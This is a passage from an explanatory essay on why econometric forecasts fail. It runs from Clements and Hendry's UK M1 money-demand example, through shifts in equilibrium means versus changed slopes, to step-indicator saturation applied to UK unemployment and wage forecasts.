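
Clements and Hendry's main example is M1, a narrow measure of the UK money supply, mostly cash and money in current accounts. Current accounts had paid no interest, so the cost of holding money was the interest people could have earned elsewhere. In 1984 a change in the law allowed banks to pay interest on these accounts. People then gave up much less by leaving money in them and began to hold far more.

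Clements and Hendry estimated a model of real money, real income, inflation and an interest rate on data from the third quarter of 1964 to the second quarter of 1985. They then used it to forecast the next sixteen quarters, up to the second quarter of 1989. The model did not include the interest paid on M1 itself. It was a good model by the usual standards, since it fitted the past well, its coefficients were precise, and the money equation had stayed constant for almost a decade.

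Its one-step forecasts then repeatedly showed real money falling during the fastest rise on record, and almost all the outcomes lay outside the 95% forecast intervals. Relative to the model's old equilibrium, people held too much money, so the model predicted that they would soon reduce their holdings. Each quarter they held more, so the apparent excess grew and the model predicted another fall. At most horizons, the forecasts for several quarters ahead were more accurate than those for the next quarter, as the algebra implies. According to Clements and Hendry, outcomes like this one prompted the change of name from "error correction" to "equilibrium correction".

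Hendry estimates how far the equilibrium moved. The interest rate on M1 averaged about 7.2% over the forecast period, and in the model's long-run relation, the effect on the logarithm of money is 7.3 times the change in that rate. The product, 0.525, corresponds to a rise of more than half in the money people would hold at given prices, spending and other interest rates. With a response of about −0.1, this shift implies a bias of about 5 percentage points a quarter.

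He then tested several equations on twenty quarters, starting in the third quarter of 1984, a year earlier than in the article with Clements. The errors below are in percentage points of quarterly growth in real money. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so it reflects both bias and scatter. For comparison, the typical error in the estimation period was 1.3.

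| Forecasting equation | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate elsewhere | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| The same equation in differences | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Interest rate elsewhere minus rate on M1 | 0.06 | 1.14 |
| The same equation in differences | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| Same growth as last quarter | below 0.001 | 2.25 |

The average error of 4.4 is close to the theoretical prediction of about 4.2, which is the expected bias averaged over all twenty quarters. Hendry approximates the shift by a step that starts in the third quarter of 1985, so it covers sixteen of the twenty. Bias makes up about four-fifths of the old equation's mean squared error.

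Nobody could have made the forecasts in the first four rows at the time, because the equations use the actual interest rates and inflation of the quarter they predict. When Hendry used a system that also forecast these variables, using the net interest rate, the average error was 0.7 and the root mean squared error was 1.59.

### What the differenced equation shows

The equation "in differences" is a useful diagnostic because Hendry did not estimate anything new for it. He took the change in the old equation from one quarter to the next, which gives

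growth forecast = last quarter's growth + response × latest change in the relation

The response and the weights inside the relation keep their old values. Average growth and the equilibrium mean are constants, so they cancel. For the single variable whose mean moves from 10 to 14, the corresponding forecast is the latest value plus 0.5 times the latest change. After readings of 10 and 12, the forecast is 13, which equals the average outcome, and later forecasts remain unbiased.

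In the M1 data, differencing reduced the average error from 4.4 to 0.4 without changing the slopes. If wrong slopes had caused most of the bias, it should have remained. The bias must therefore have come mainly from the constants that differencing removed.

The test does not identify which constant moved, because differencing removes both. It also does not show that the slopes stayed the same. A slope change that left the mean alone would have caused little bias in either version, and if the change had moved the mean, differencing would have removed most of the bias.

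It also leaves open why the equilibrium moved, since any other lasting influence missing from the model would have looked the same. The third row of the table provides evidence that interest on deposits was responsible. Its equation is identical to the failed one for the years before 1984, and the bias almost disappears once the equation subtracts the interest paid on M1.

The M1 failure involved both a missing variable and a shifted mean. Leaving out the interest rate on M1 did no harm while that rate was zero. Including it would not have fully solved the problem for someone forecasting in 1984. The money equation would no longer have needed a shift, but the shift would have reappeared in the equation for the net interest rate, which Hendry's system could not forecast well.

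### How a rule without causes can forecast better

The last row of the table comes from a rule that predicts money will grow as fast as it did last quarter, without using interest rates, income or inflation. Its root mean squared error was less than half that of the failed equation. Clements and Hendry explain that such rules do well after a shift because last quarter's actual growth already contains the effects of the new equilibrium and of every variable the forecaster has left out, and because the rule has no coefficients to estimate. They concede that the rule only follows events closely and does not really forecast them.

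The rule's forecasts are noisier because last quarter's growth includes last quarter's shock. The rule carries that shock forward, so each forecast error contains two shocks instead of one. If the adjustment to equilibrium is slow, the rule's mean squared error is about twice the variance of the shocks. A causal model with an outdated mean has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the shocks plus the square of its bias. The rule therefore forecasts better once that bias exceeds about one standard deviation of the shocks. For M1, the bias is more than three standard deviations, and Hendry calculates that the causal model's mean squared error is about six times the rule's. The equation with the right interest rate was still more accurate than both, so knowing the causes helped considerably when the model included the one that had changed.

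Hendry and Mizon give a more extreme example. Suppose national output depends only on the exchange rate, and then, without the forecaster knowing, depends only on the interest rate. Last year's output has no influence on this year's in either period. Yet a forecast that output will stay the same can be less biased than one from the exchange-rate model, because last year's output already reflects the effect of the interest rate. The no-change forecast is still useless for policy, because it implies that changing the interest rate has no effect on output.

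Which method forecasts best also depends on how often the forecaster makes a new forecast. Hendry cites a study by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen of the model used at Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. When they forecast twelve quarters from a single starting point, the Bank's model did well and the equivalent of the "same growth" rule did worst. When they split the same twelve quarters into three separate four-quarter forecasts, the rule did best more often than any other method. More starting points meant more forecasts made soon after a shift, and shorter horizons gave the rule's noise less time to build up. The Bank's model also had the advantage of being given the true future values of its outside variables.

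The simple rule can forecast better than the causal model without a shift in the mean. Hendry shows that this can happen even if nothing in the economy changes, as long as the causal model omits an important variable that changes slowly. In his example, the omitted variable must carry over more than three-quarters of its value from one period to the next. Such a variable also produces runs of errors with the same sign, but it would have left similar runs in the model's past residuals. The M1 equation's residuals had no such runs before 1984.

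## Why wrong slopes, missing variables and estimation error seldom cause failure

Forecast failure requires errors much larger than the model's past errors. A fault in the model can cause it only by biasing the forecasts or by adding scatter that was not already in the past errors. After a run of bad forecasts, economists usually suspect that the model left out a variable, that people now respond differently, or that the coefficients were inaccurate from the start. All of these faults can make forecasts worse without causing forecast failure.

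### Missing variables

Suppose that an outcome y depends on two predictors, x and z, both observed in the previous quarter. Write each predictor as a deviation from its mean:

y(t) = m + a × (x(t−1) − mean of x) + c × (z(t−1) − mean of z) + shock

Any linear equation with an intercept can take this form, because the predictors' average contributions move into the constant. Both deviations average zero, so m is the mean of y.

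Now suppose the forecaster leaves out z. Part of z's movement may follow x, so split the deviation of z into d times the deviation of x, plus a remainder r that averages zero and has no correlation with x. The equation becomes

y(t) = m + (a + c × d) × (x(t−1) − mean of x) + c × r(t−1) + shock

A regression of y on x alone estimates m and the combined coefficient a + c × d. Its forecast errors consist of the last two terms, which average zero and have the variance

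variance of the shock + c² × variance of r

If c and both variances are 1, leaving out z doubles the error variance, and the typical error rises from 1 to about 1.4. But the model's past errors consisted of the same two terms, so its past fit was just as poor. As long as the means, variances and correlations stay the same, the forecasts will be about as accurate as the past fit. Hendry concludes that forecast failure is unlikely in an unchanging world, however badly specified the model is.

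When a model omits z, the coefficient on x includes part of the effect of z. This makes it a poor measure of what x does to y, but it is still the right coefficient for forecasting y from x alone. If the relation between x and z changes, the old coefficient becomes wrong for forecasting too. However, it multiplies the deviation of x from its mean, which averages zero, so the forecasts become more scattered but not biased.

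The argument holds only if the model has an intercept and its past uncertainty is measured correctly. Without an intercept, the forecasts are biased whenever m is not zero. A missing variable that changes slowly makes neighbouring residuals similar, and the usual formulas then tend to understate the uncertainty, so a test may indicate failure although nothing has changed. Economists usually add more past values to the equation to remove this similarity between residuals.

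Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, illustrate the argument with artificial data. The variable they forecast depends on its own previous value, with a slope of 0.8, and on an outside variable whose future values the forecaster knows. When they left out the outside variable, the forecasts were clearly worse but stayed within their forecast intervals, which were wider because the model had fitted the past less well. This was a single random draw of 50 observations, so the argument depends mostly on the algebra.

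### Changed slopes

A slope that changes after the forecast was not part of the model's past errors, so the argument about missing variables does not cover it. Hendry and Mizon, in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, work out its effect for one predictor with a mean of zero:

error = (new slope − old slope) × predictor + shock

The average error is zero. The variance is

(new slope − old slope)² × variance of the predictor + variance of the shock

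The first term adds new scatter to the forecast errors. A large enough change in a slope can cause forecast failure as Clements and Hendry define it, even though the errors have no consistent sign. Whether it does in practice depends on the term's size.

Hendry and Mizon consider a slope that changes by twice the standard deviation of the shocks, which multiplies the error variance by 1 + 4 × the variance of the predictor. They say this can be hard to detect; how hard depends on the predictor's variance. If that variance is 0.01, the error variance rises by 4%. If it is 1, the error variance is five times as large, and a test on twenty forecasts would almost certainly detect the change.

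For a variable that depends on its own past, the added scatter is often modest. In the earlier example, the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the mean stays at 10. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the average squared one-step error is about 1.25 once the variable has settled into its new pattern. A 5% test that compares twenty such errors with the past error variance would detect the change about one time in five. When the mean moves from 10 to 14 and the slope stays at 0.5, the average squared error is 5, and the same test would detect the change almost every time.

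In one of Hendry and Mizon's experiments with artificial data, almost everything about the model is wrong. They left an outside variable with a mean of 10 out of the forecasting model, then cut the slope in the process generating the data from 0.8 to 0.4 and raised the intercept from 10 to 50. The mean of the series stayed at 100, and the ten forecasts showed no sign of failure. When they halved the slope but left the intercept alone, the forecasts failed badly because the mean moved.

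In Clements and Hendry's two-variable simulation, huge changes in the slopes hardly showed in the plots, but the shift in the means was obvious even when it lasted only one period. The plots are better evidence than the reported sizes of the changes, because the size of a slope change in error standard deviations depends on the data's units. If the data are in logarithms and shocks have a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1%, a slope change of 0.4 is 40 standard deviations. If the same data are in percentages, the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, and the same change is 0.4 standard deviations.

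### Changes that tests miss

Hendry measured how often standard tests detect a change in slopes. He simulated two variables that both average zero, each depending on the previous values of both. The series had 120 observations, and the slopes changed halfway through.

| Effect of last period's value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First variable on itself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second variable on the first | −0.20 | 0.20 |
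| First variable on the second | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second variable on itself | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Three of the four coefficients changed sign. Hendry repeated the experiment 1,000 times and applied Chow tests, a standard check of whether an equation's coefficients have stayed constant. He used critical values for a known break date, which give the tests their best chance of detecting a break. The tests rejected constancy in roughly 5% of samples without a break, as they should at the 5% level, and in fewer than 25% of samples with the break. *On detectable and non-detectable structural change* (Hendry, 2000) covers the question in more detail and shows that much smaller changes are easy to detect if they move the means.

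The figure is low partly because of the kind of test. Hendry's tests use the sum of squared residuals as the sample grows, so they mainly detect a worsening fit in the later data. A test that compares coefficients estimated separately in each half of the sample would do much better. By the standard large-sample formula, its power in this experiment is above 90% if the economist knows the break date, and lower otherwise. "Non-detectable" is therefore too strong a word for the change.

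The change does make forecasts less accurate. If a forecaster knew the old coefficients and kept using them, the variance of the one-step errors would eventually rise by about a fifth for the first variable and three-fifths for the second, though the errors would still average zero.

A change that hardly shows in the forecasts can still make policy advice wrong. Economists often use such models to work out how a shock to one variable, such as an interest rate, affects the others over the following quarters. An economist who does not notice the break will fit one model to the whole sample, and its coefficients will be averages of the old and new ones. If 25% of the data comes from after the break, the estimated effect of the second variable on the first will be about −0.1, although the true effect is now +0.2. A policymaker who raised the second variable to lower the first would then raise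 the first instead. In Hendry's simulation, the estimated responses sometimes resembled those from before the break and sometimes those from after it.

Most policy changes move the mean of some variable, and Hendry finds some consolation in this. If the policymaker in the example raises the average of the second variable by 2, the first variable rises by 0.4 in the next period, while the model predicts a fall of 0.2. The error of 0.6 now has a consistent sign, which exposes the wrong slope. Hendry sees forecast failure as a way to learn about such faults, but admits that this is "cold comfort" to the policymaker, who has already acted on the wrong advice.

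### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, their behaviour changes too, and the coefficients of a model estimated under the old policy no longer hold. Many economists took the forecast failures of the 1970s as evidence for this view and turned to models with "rational expectations", in which people make the best possible forecasts from the information they have.

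Hendry's main reply, which follows from the algebra, is that a change in the coefficients Lucas had in mind, those describing how people respond to other variables, does not bias forecasts if the means do not change. Systematic failure is therefore poor evidence that those coefficients have changed. Hendry accepts that changed responses may cause failure indirectly, by shifting an equilibrium mean.

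Hendry also questions whether people's forecasting rules change as much as Lucas assumed. To form rational expectations in an economy with unforeseen shifts, people would have to know every relevant variable and how its influence changes over time. He thinks sensible people would learn to use simple rules instead, such as expecting prices to rise as fast as they did last quarter. The forecasts would change with events, but the rule need not change when policy does, so a model that represents expectations by last quarter's inflation could keep its coefficients. Hendry offers little direct evidence here that people behave this way.

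Economists have found few clear cases of the coefficient changes that Lucas predicted. Hendry, citing a survey by Ericsson and Irons, gives two possible reasons. People may follow fixed rules, or their responses may change without the tests detecting it. If the tests have low power, they would find few changes either way, so the lack of clear cases is weaker evidence that people follow fixed rules.

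Lucas was mainly concerned with using models to judge policies, and Hendry's results partly support him on this. If responses can change without much effect on the forecasts, a good forecasting record does not show that a model's policy advice is sound.

### Estimation error and collinearity

Even a correct model has to estimate its coefficients from limited data. For a regression with k coefficients and T past observations, Hendry gives the forecast-error variance as approximately

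variance of the shock × (1 + k / T)

Estimating ten coefficients from 100 observations raises the variance of the forecast errors by 10%, and the typical error by about 5%. Proper tests for forecast failure allow for this. In Hendry and Mizon's artificial data, forecasts from the estimated coefficients were almost identical to those from the true ones.

Forecasters often prefer models with few coefficients, and Hendry looked for a formal reason. He compared two forecasts of a variable with a mean of zero, one using an estimated slope on the variable's past value and one setting that slope to zero. For a forecast h periods ahead, estimating the slope is better only if the true slope is more than about h times the estimate's standard error. Four quarters ahead, even a slope three times the standard error is better set to zero. But at that horizon both forecasts are close to the mean, so the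 difference is tiny, and Hendry and Clements found only small gains from simpler models in their simulations.

Predictors are collinear when they move so closely together that their separate effects are hard to estimate. Suppose a model contains two interest rates that have almost always moved together. It may estimate the effect of their common movement well but the effect of the gap between them badly. The bad estimate hardly affects the forecasts while the gap stays nearly constant, because it multiplies a number that hardly varies.

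Forecasts can become much less accurate if the two rates begin to move apart. In Hendry's formula, each independent combination of predictors adds 1/T in an unchanging world. If its variance changes, it instead adds the ratio of its new variance to its old variance, divided by T. In his example, one combination's variance rose from 0.001 in the past to 0.1 in the forecast period, a ratio of 100. With 100 observations, it adds 100/100, or 1, which doubles the forecast-error variance even though every true coefficient has stayed the same.

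If the average gap between the two rates has not changed, the errors still average zero over many possible samples. If the gap has changed, a forecaster with one badly estimated coefficient will keep missing in the same direction. Clements and Hendry point out that the rates' separate movement also supplies the information needed to estimate the coefficients precisely. When the forecaster re-estimates the model, the coefficients become precise because the collinearity has gone, which helps to distinguish this problem from a location shift.

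### Overfitting

An economist who tries many variables and keeps those that fit will pick up some accidental patterns. These patterns make the forecasts worse. Unlike a missing variable, they also make the past errors against which the forecasts are judged too small.

Irrelevant variables kept by chance usually have a small effect if the selection is strict. Hendry and Mizon calculate that testing 40 irrelevant variables at the 5% level keeps two on average. With 100 observations, these two would make the past error variance look about 9% too small and raise the forecast-error variance by about 11%. With a 1% test, an average of 0.4 variables remain, and each effect is about 3%. By comparison, the mean squared forecast error of the failed UK money equation was about 14 times its past error variance.

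Clements and Hendry (2002), in *Modelling methodology and forecast failure*, used simulations to study methods that start from a large model and remove variables that tests show to be unimportant. They found little evidence that these methods overfit enough to make tests for forecast failure reject much too often. The finding does not extend to every way of building a model, and they note that overfitting can matter when the sample is very small relative to the number of variables.

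### When these faults do cause failure

A missing variable biases the forecasts if its own mean shifts. In the equation with x and z, a rise of 2 in the mean of z makes forecasts from x alone too low by 2 × c. This is how leaving out the interest rate on M1 became so costly after 1984. If the mean of x moves too, the bias is

c × (change in the mean of z − d × change in the mean of x)

The bias disappears if the means of x and z still follow their old relation, because x then stands in for the missing variable.

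An irrelevant variable included in the model can do the same damage. It may have a sizeable coefficient because it happened to be correlated with an important variable that the economist left out. If its mean then shifts, the forecasts shift even though the outcomes don't. Hendry notes that re-estimating the model after the shift will show that the variable is irrelevant, and the model will fit well again.

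An economist cannot guard against both dangers just by using fewer variables or more. Dropping a variable protects the forecasts from later shifts in its mean if it was irrelevant, but exposes them to those shifts if it mattered. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, found that an old rule for a stable world still works when there are breaks. The rule is, roughly, to keep a variable if its true effect is larger than the standard error of its estimate. Conventional significance tests require an estimate about twice its standard error, so the rule favours somewhat larger models. Castle and colleagues also warn that irrelevant variables whose means shift can make the forecasts worse.

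A wrong trend has much the same effect as a moving mean. Suppose a series rises by 0.5 a quarter and an economist fits a constant mean to 40 quarters of data. The fitted mean will lie near the middle of the sample, about 10 below the latest values, and the forecasts will fall another 0.5 behind every quarter. The past residuals average zero only because the negative early ones cancel the positive late ones. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, treat a badly estimated trend as the same kind of mistake as a missing one.

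Outside variables also cause difficulty because the forecaster must often predict them too. Hendry and Mizon compare a model that includes such a variable with one that omits it. Suppose each extra dollar on the oil price adds 0.1 to the outcome, and the average price rises from 50 to 80 dollars. Without the oil price, the model's forecasts are too low by 3 on average. With it, the average shortfall is 0.1 × (80 − the average oil forecast). If the oil forecasters still predict 50, the shortfall is also 3. If they predict 60, it falls to 2, and if they predict 120, the model's forecasts are too high by 4.

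Including the variable therefore reduces the bias only if the oil forecasts are closer to the new mean than the old mean is, which here means between 50 and 110 dollars. If the average price has not changed, even perfect oil forecasts cannot reduce the bias, though they do reduce the scatter.

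## When a changed slope moves the mean

When the slope changes, forecasts stay unbiased only if the intercept also changes by exactly enough to keep the mean the same. For example, a variable with an intercept of 5 and a slope of 0.9 has an equilibrium mean of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. If the slope falls to 0.8, the intercept has to double to 10 to keep the mean at 50. If the intercept stays at 5, the mean halves to 25. By comparison, lowering the intercept from 5 to 4 with the slope still at 0.9 moves the mean only to 40.

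The slope has such a large effect because it is close to one. The formula divides by 1 − slope, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles that divisor. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower the mean only from 10 to 8.3. Many economic series have slopes near one because they change slowly, so a small change in their dynamics can move their means a long way.

### Direct and induced shifts

Castle and colleagues (2024) call a shift in the equilibrium mean direct if only the intercept changed and induced if only the slope changed. Both parameters can also change at once.

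A forecaster who keeps using the old equation will make different errors depending on whether the intercept or the slope has changed. If the mean falls from 50 to 25 because the intercept has dropped from 5 to 2.5, the one-step forecasts are too high by 2.5 on average in every period. If the mean falls to 25 because the slope has dropped to 0.8, the forecasts are too high by a tenth of the latest value. That is 5 at first, 4.5 a period later, and 2.5 once the variable has settled at 25.

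### Predictors that do not average zero

An outside predictor adds a term to the formula for the mean:

mean = (intercept + coefficient × predictor mean) / (1 − slope)

Hendry and Mizon used this formula in their 2011 taxonomy to derive a result that surprised them. A changed slope biases the forecasts if the predictor's mean is not zero, even when the equation has no intercept and the forecaster knows every coefficient and the predictor's future values. With a coefficient of 1 on the predictor, a predictor mean of 5 and a slope of 0.5, the outcome's mean is 10. If the slope rises to 0.75, the mean doubles to 20. The old equation's one-step forecasts are too low by 2.5 on average at first, then by 3.1, and the shortfall grows towards 5.

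They illustrated this with artificial data, making five one-step forecasts after 100 observations. The forecasts stayed inside their intervals after the slope changed when both the intercept and the predictor's mean were zero, but clearly failed after the same change when either was 5. Leaving the predictor out of the model made little difference to the failure, because the predictor's own mean had not moved.

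A change in the coefficient on the predictor also moves the mean. If the slope stays at 0.5 and the coefficient rises from 1 to 2, the mean again goes from 10 to 20. Castle and colleagues class this as a direct shift, because the variable's response to its own past has not changed and the product of the coefficient and the predictor's mean enters the formula just as the intercept does. A direct shift can therefore come from a changed response to the predictor as well as from a changed level. For example, if consumers begin to spend more of each extra pound of income, average spending rises and the shift counts as direct.

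### Breaks before the forecast origin

The original taxonomy placed the change just after the forecaster published, when the variable had settled around its old mean. Castle and colleagues moved the break back into the sample. The forecaster then estimates the model partly on data from before the break, and the forecasts start from a value that may still be on its way to the new mean. In the earlier notation, with mₚ and bₚ for the mean and slope that the estimates average, the average error h periods ahead is approximately

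(1 − bₚʰ) × (m∗ − mₚ) + ((b∗)ʰ − bₚʰ) × (average latest value − m∗)

The product on the left is the familiar error from an outdated mean. The product on the right, which is new, multiplies the error in the slope by the gap between the last observation and the new mean. In the original taxonomy, the errors from a wrong slope averaged out because the variable was as often above its mean as below it. Soon after a break, the variable is mostly on one side of the new mean, so these errors do not average out.

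Suppose the intercept is 5 and the slope is 0.9, so the mean is 50. The slope drops to 0.5 for ten periods and then returns to 0.9, while the intercept stays the same. During the ten periods the variable falls almost to its temporary mean of 10. Five periods after the slope recovers, the variable has climbed back to only about 26.4 on average, 23.6 below 50. A forecaster who knows that the mean is 50 but puts the slope at 0.8 will predict 31.1 for the next period, while the outcome will average 28.8. The forecast is 2.4 too high on average, entirely because the forecaster has the wrong slope.

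With a slope of 0.9, the gap takes between six and seven periods to halve. An old break can still spoil forecasts after the gap has closed, because it remains in the estimation sample, so the estimated coefficients mix the old values with the new. An equation with no terms for breaks partly avoids this problem, because its estimated slope drifts towards one.

If the slope changes but the mean does not, both products average zero and the change causes no systematic errors, as in the original taxonomy.

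### Modelling the break

A natural remedy is to find past breaks and put them in the model. Castle and colleagues start with a method called step-indicator saturation. For every date in the sample, the software creates a step, a variable that equals one up to that date and zero afterwards. There are about as many steps as observations, so the software searches through them in blocks and keeps those that pass a very strict test. Each step it keeps gives the model a different intercept before and after that date.

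Steps alone cannot represent a changed slope. Castle and colleagues therefore add a stage in which they multiply each selected step by the variable's previous value. These products, called interactions, let the slope differ before and after the break. The software then selects again from the steps and interactions. The shift looks direct if the software keeps the step and induced if it keeps the interaction.

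They tested the procedure on artificial series of 45 observations, with one break after observation 30 and a second after observation 40 that reversed the first. They generated 10,000 series for each design, with shocks of standard deviation 1. The table gives the root mean squared error of one-step forecasts for four of the designs. "Known breaks" means that the forecaster knew which parameters had changed and when, and had to estimate only their values.

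| Change during observations 31 to 40 | Known breaks | No breaks modelled | Steps only | Steps and interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Intercept from 5 to 1, slope 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.81 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Slope from 0.9 to 0.5, intercept 5 | 1.22 | 2.45 | 3.45 | 1.53 |
| Slope from 0.5 to 0.9, intercept 5 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.75 | 1.21 |

Either lowering the intercept to 1 or lowering the slope to 0.5 reduces the mean from 50 to 10. Step indicators remove most of the resulting forecast error when the intercept changed, but when the slope changed, they make the forecasts worse than ignoring the breaks would. Interactions remove most of that extra error, though they make the forecasts slightly less accurate when it was the intercept that changed.

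The model with steps had fitted the past very well. Its typical residual in the design with the falling slope was 1.06, close to the true value of 1, so its forecast errors of 3.45 are forecast failure in Clements and Hendry's sense. The model that ignored the breaks had a typical residual of 3.79 and forecast errors of 2.45, so it did not fail by the same definition, although its errors were twice those of the forecaster who knew the breaks.

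The steps forecast badly because they give each stretch of data its own intercept but impose one slope on all three. In a rough calculation, the steep fall after observation 30 dominates the estimate of that slope and pulls it down to about 0.55. The variable climbs from 14 to 26 in the last five observations, on its way to a new mean of 50, but the low slope makes the model's estimate of that mean 25. The same calculation gives a forecast of 25.6 for the next period, about 3 below the average outcome. In the design where the slope rises and then returns to 0.5, the variable is back within one unit of its mean after five periods, so all the errors are smaller.

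The procedure is less reliable at telling the two kinds of shift apart. When the slope fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the final model kept the correct interaction for the first break in 65% of the series. When the slope fell only to 0.8, the model kept the interaction in 30% and the step in 67%, so it misclassified the induced shift as a direct one more often than not. The steps still detected that break in 96% of the series, compared with 8% when the intercept fell from 5 to 4, because the lower slope immediately reduces the variable by 5, while the lower intercept reduces it by only 1.

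Castle and colleagues also made forecasts by differencing each model, as Hendry did with the failed money equation. In the design where the slope fell to 0.5, differencing reduced the error to between 1.34 and 1.37 for all three forecasters who did not know the breaks, even the one who ignored them. It raised the error of the forecaster who knew the breaks from 1.22 to 1.32. A forecaster who only wants the next figure can therefore do well without knowing whether the intercept or the slope has changed.

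### Unemployment, wages and the lockdown

The method's best result with real data is for the UK unemployment rate. Castle and colleagues estimated an equation on annual data from 1862 to 2009 and used it to forecast the next twelve years. The equation predicts unemployment from its rate in each of the previous two years and a stand-in for the profitability of hiring (the long-term interest rate minus inflation and output growth). They used the actual values of this stand-in for the forecast years, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time.

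Without any breaks, the root mean squared forecast error was 0.67 percentage points. Adding seven steps reduced it only to 0.65. Castle and colleagues then took the step that ends in 1974, the one closest to the forecast period, and added its interaction with the previous year's unemployment to the variables the software could select. The software kept the interaction and dropped the step, and the error fell to 0.40.

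The two models with breaks imply nearly the same mean for unemployment. If the profitability measure is zero, both imply an equilibrium rate of a little over 2% in the decades before 1974 and a little over 7% afterwards. They differ in how strongly unemployment depends on its own past. The coefficients on the two previous years add up to 0.72 throughout in the model with steps, but to 0.66 until 1974 and 0.89 afterwards in the model with the interaction. Most of the improvement thus seems to have come from better slopes, which matter when unemployment is far from its mean.

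Past data gave little reason to prefer either model, since both had a typical residual of 0.81 points. None of the three equations suffered forecast failure, because their errors after 2009 were smaller than their past residuals. The application therefore shows that modelling a changed slope can make forecasts more accurate, but not that it can correct forecast failure.

Modelling the breaks made the wage forecasts worse. Castle and colleagues used a Phillips curve, an equation that relates wage growth to unemployment and expected inflation, and they used the previous year's inflation as the expected rate. They estimated the equation on UK data for 1862 to 2009 and forecast 2010 to 2018.

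| Wage equation | Root mean squared error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Phillips curve, no breaks | 1.89 |
| With steps | 3.36 |
| With steps and all their interactions | 2.94 |
| With selected steps and interactions | 2.59 |
| Wage growth on its own past | 1.68 |
| Automatic average of simple methods | 1.25 |

All nine forecasts from the equation with steps were well above the outcomes. The coefficients suggest why. With inflation at 2% and unemployment steady at 6%, predicted wage growth is about 3.4% without breaks, 4.5% with selected steps and interactions, and 5.2% with steps alone. The last step ends in 1975, so the intercept after that date describes the years from 1976 to 2009. By modelling the old breaks, Castle and colleagues tied the forecasts more closely to the average of those years, and wage growth after 2009 was lower. This looks like another shift in the mean, which the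 earlier breaks could not have revealed. A standard test found no forecast failure in any version, but it compares forecast errors with the errors in fitting the past, which were already large.

In the final wage equation, the software kept steps for the First World War and interactions for the oil crisis. The response of wages to the previous year's inflation was about 0.5 until 1973, 1.4 in 1974 and 1975, and 0.7 afterwards. Castle and colleagues read this as an induced shift because, they argue, the crisis changed the dynamics of inflation. But by their own definition the shift would be direct, since past inflation is an outside predictor in this equation, which contains no past wage growth. They also warn that the equation fails several tests and omits variables, so the changed coefficient does not prove that people formed their expectations differently.

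The research began with an even worse result. Castle and colleagues fitted an equation to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, which included the first lockdowns, and forecast output until June 2022. An equation using only the previous month's output fitted the lockdown period very badly but forecast well. When they added four steps and three one-month terms, the equation followed the collapse and recovery closely but forecast very badly.

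They expected a changed slope to explain the failure, but adding interactions did not fix the forecasts. They then removed all the steps and kept only one-month terms for March and April 2020, or for March through May. They chose those months from a separate study of the pandemic, and concluded that the dynamics had not changed after all and that such modelling often takes judgement. An economist who knew that the government had ordered much of the economy to close, and would reopen it, had information about how long the fall would last that no search of the output figures could supply.

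### Where the zero lies

Because a changed slope can move the mean, a critic may suspect that the contrast between harmful means and harmless slopes partly depends on how the model is written. Suppose the variable with an intercept of 5 and a slope of 0.9 is the percentage of households that own their home. When the slope falls to 0.8, it induces a shift in the mean from 50% to 25%. Another forecaster models the percentage that do not own their home. For that variable, the same process has an intercept of 5 and a slope of 0.9 before the change, and an intercept of 15 and a slope of 0.8 after it. The two forecasters make errors of the same size, with opposite signs, but only the second finds that the intercept has moved.

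Labour economists have met the same difficulty in studying pay gaps. They compare the wage equations of two groups and split the part of the gap that education and experience don't explain into a part due to different intercepts and a part due to different returns to, say, schooling. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, shows that this split depends on the zero point chosen for each predictor. If the returns differ by 1% a year and an economist counts schooling from a point ten years earlier, ten percentage points move from the intercepts to the returns, while the total stays the same. Jann concludes that the split is meaningful only for predictors with a natural zero. Even a natural zero may not settle the split, since a home ownership variable can count either owners or non-owners as zero, and both choices are natural.

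The objection also applies to the unemployment equation, where the software kept an interaction and dropped the matching step. This assumes that the old and new periods would give the same forecast if the previous year's unemployment had been zero. If Castle and colleagues had modelled the percentage of the workforce in jobs instead, they would have needed both terms to describe the same change. Statisticians usually keep both, and *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (2012) explains that dropping one gives the origin a special position. *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions* (2014) cites a related argument by Peixoto, that a well-formulated model should not depend on how the predictors are coded. But keeping every term can increase the error, which in the wage application was 2.94, against 2.59 when the software could drop terms.

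The best reply is that the theory is about the mean of the outcome, which Hendry explicitly separates from the intercept in his 2000 paper. Recoding cannot change how far that mean has moved. Ownership falls by 25 points and non-ownership rises by 25. Both forecasters miss by 5 points on average in their first forecast after the change. Measuring every predictor from its own mean is also less arbitrary than other choices, because the equation's constant then equals the average outcome, which anyone can calculate from the data.

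This preserves the claim that forecasts become biased when the mean moves and the model does not adjust, and the finding that changes in slopes do little harm when the mean stays the same. But it does not show that people's responses were constant when a forecast failed. Most economic predictors have a nonzero average, so a changed response will usually move the mean unless the intercept offsets it. The changed response then causes the forecast failure by moving the mean. That weakens Hendry's argument against Lucas that systematic forecast failure is poor evidence of changed behaviour.

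Whether the intercept offsets the change depends on how people behave. If households react to the difference between their income and what they regard as normal, a stronger reaction makes their spending vary more but leaves its average about the same. But if firms react to the level of a tax, average investment falls when they react more strongly, because the tax is always above zero. Hendry and Mizon accept that the link between the means of predictor and outcome depends on which features of people's plans stay constant, and Hendry calls the assumption that parameters can vary independently "crucial". Differencing can repair the next forecast in both cases, but a government that wants to know what a tax cut would do has to find out which case it faces.

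## How far the forecasting record supports the claim

Algebra can show how a shift in the mean affects forecasts, but not how many recorded forecast failures resulted from such a shift rather than from changed slopes, rising volatility or overfitting.

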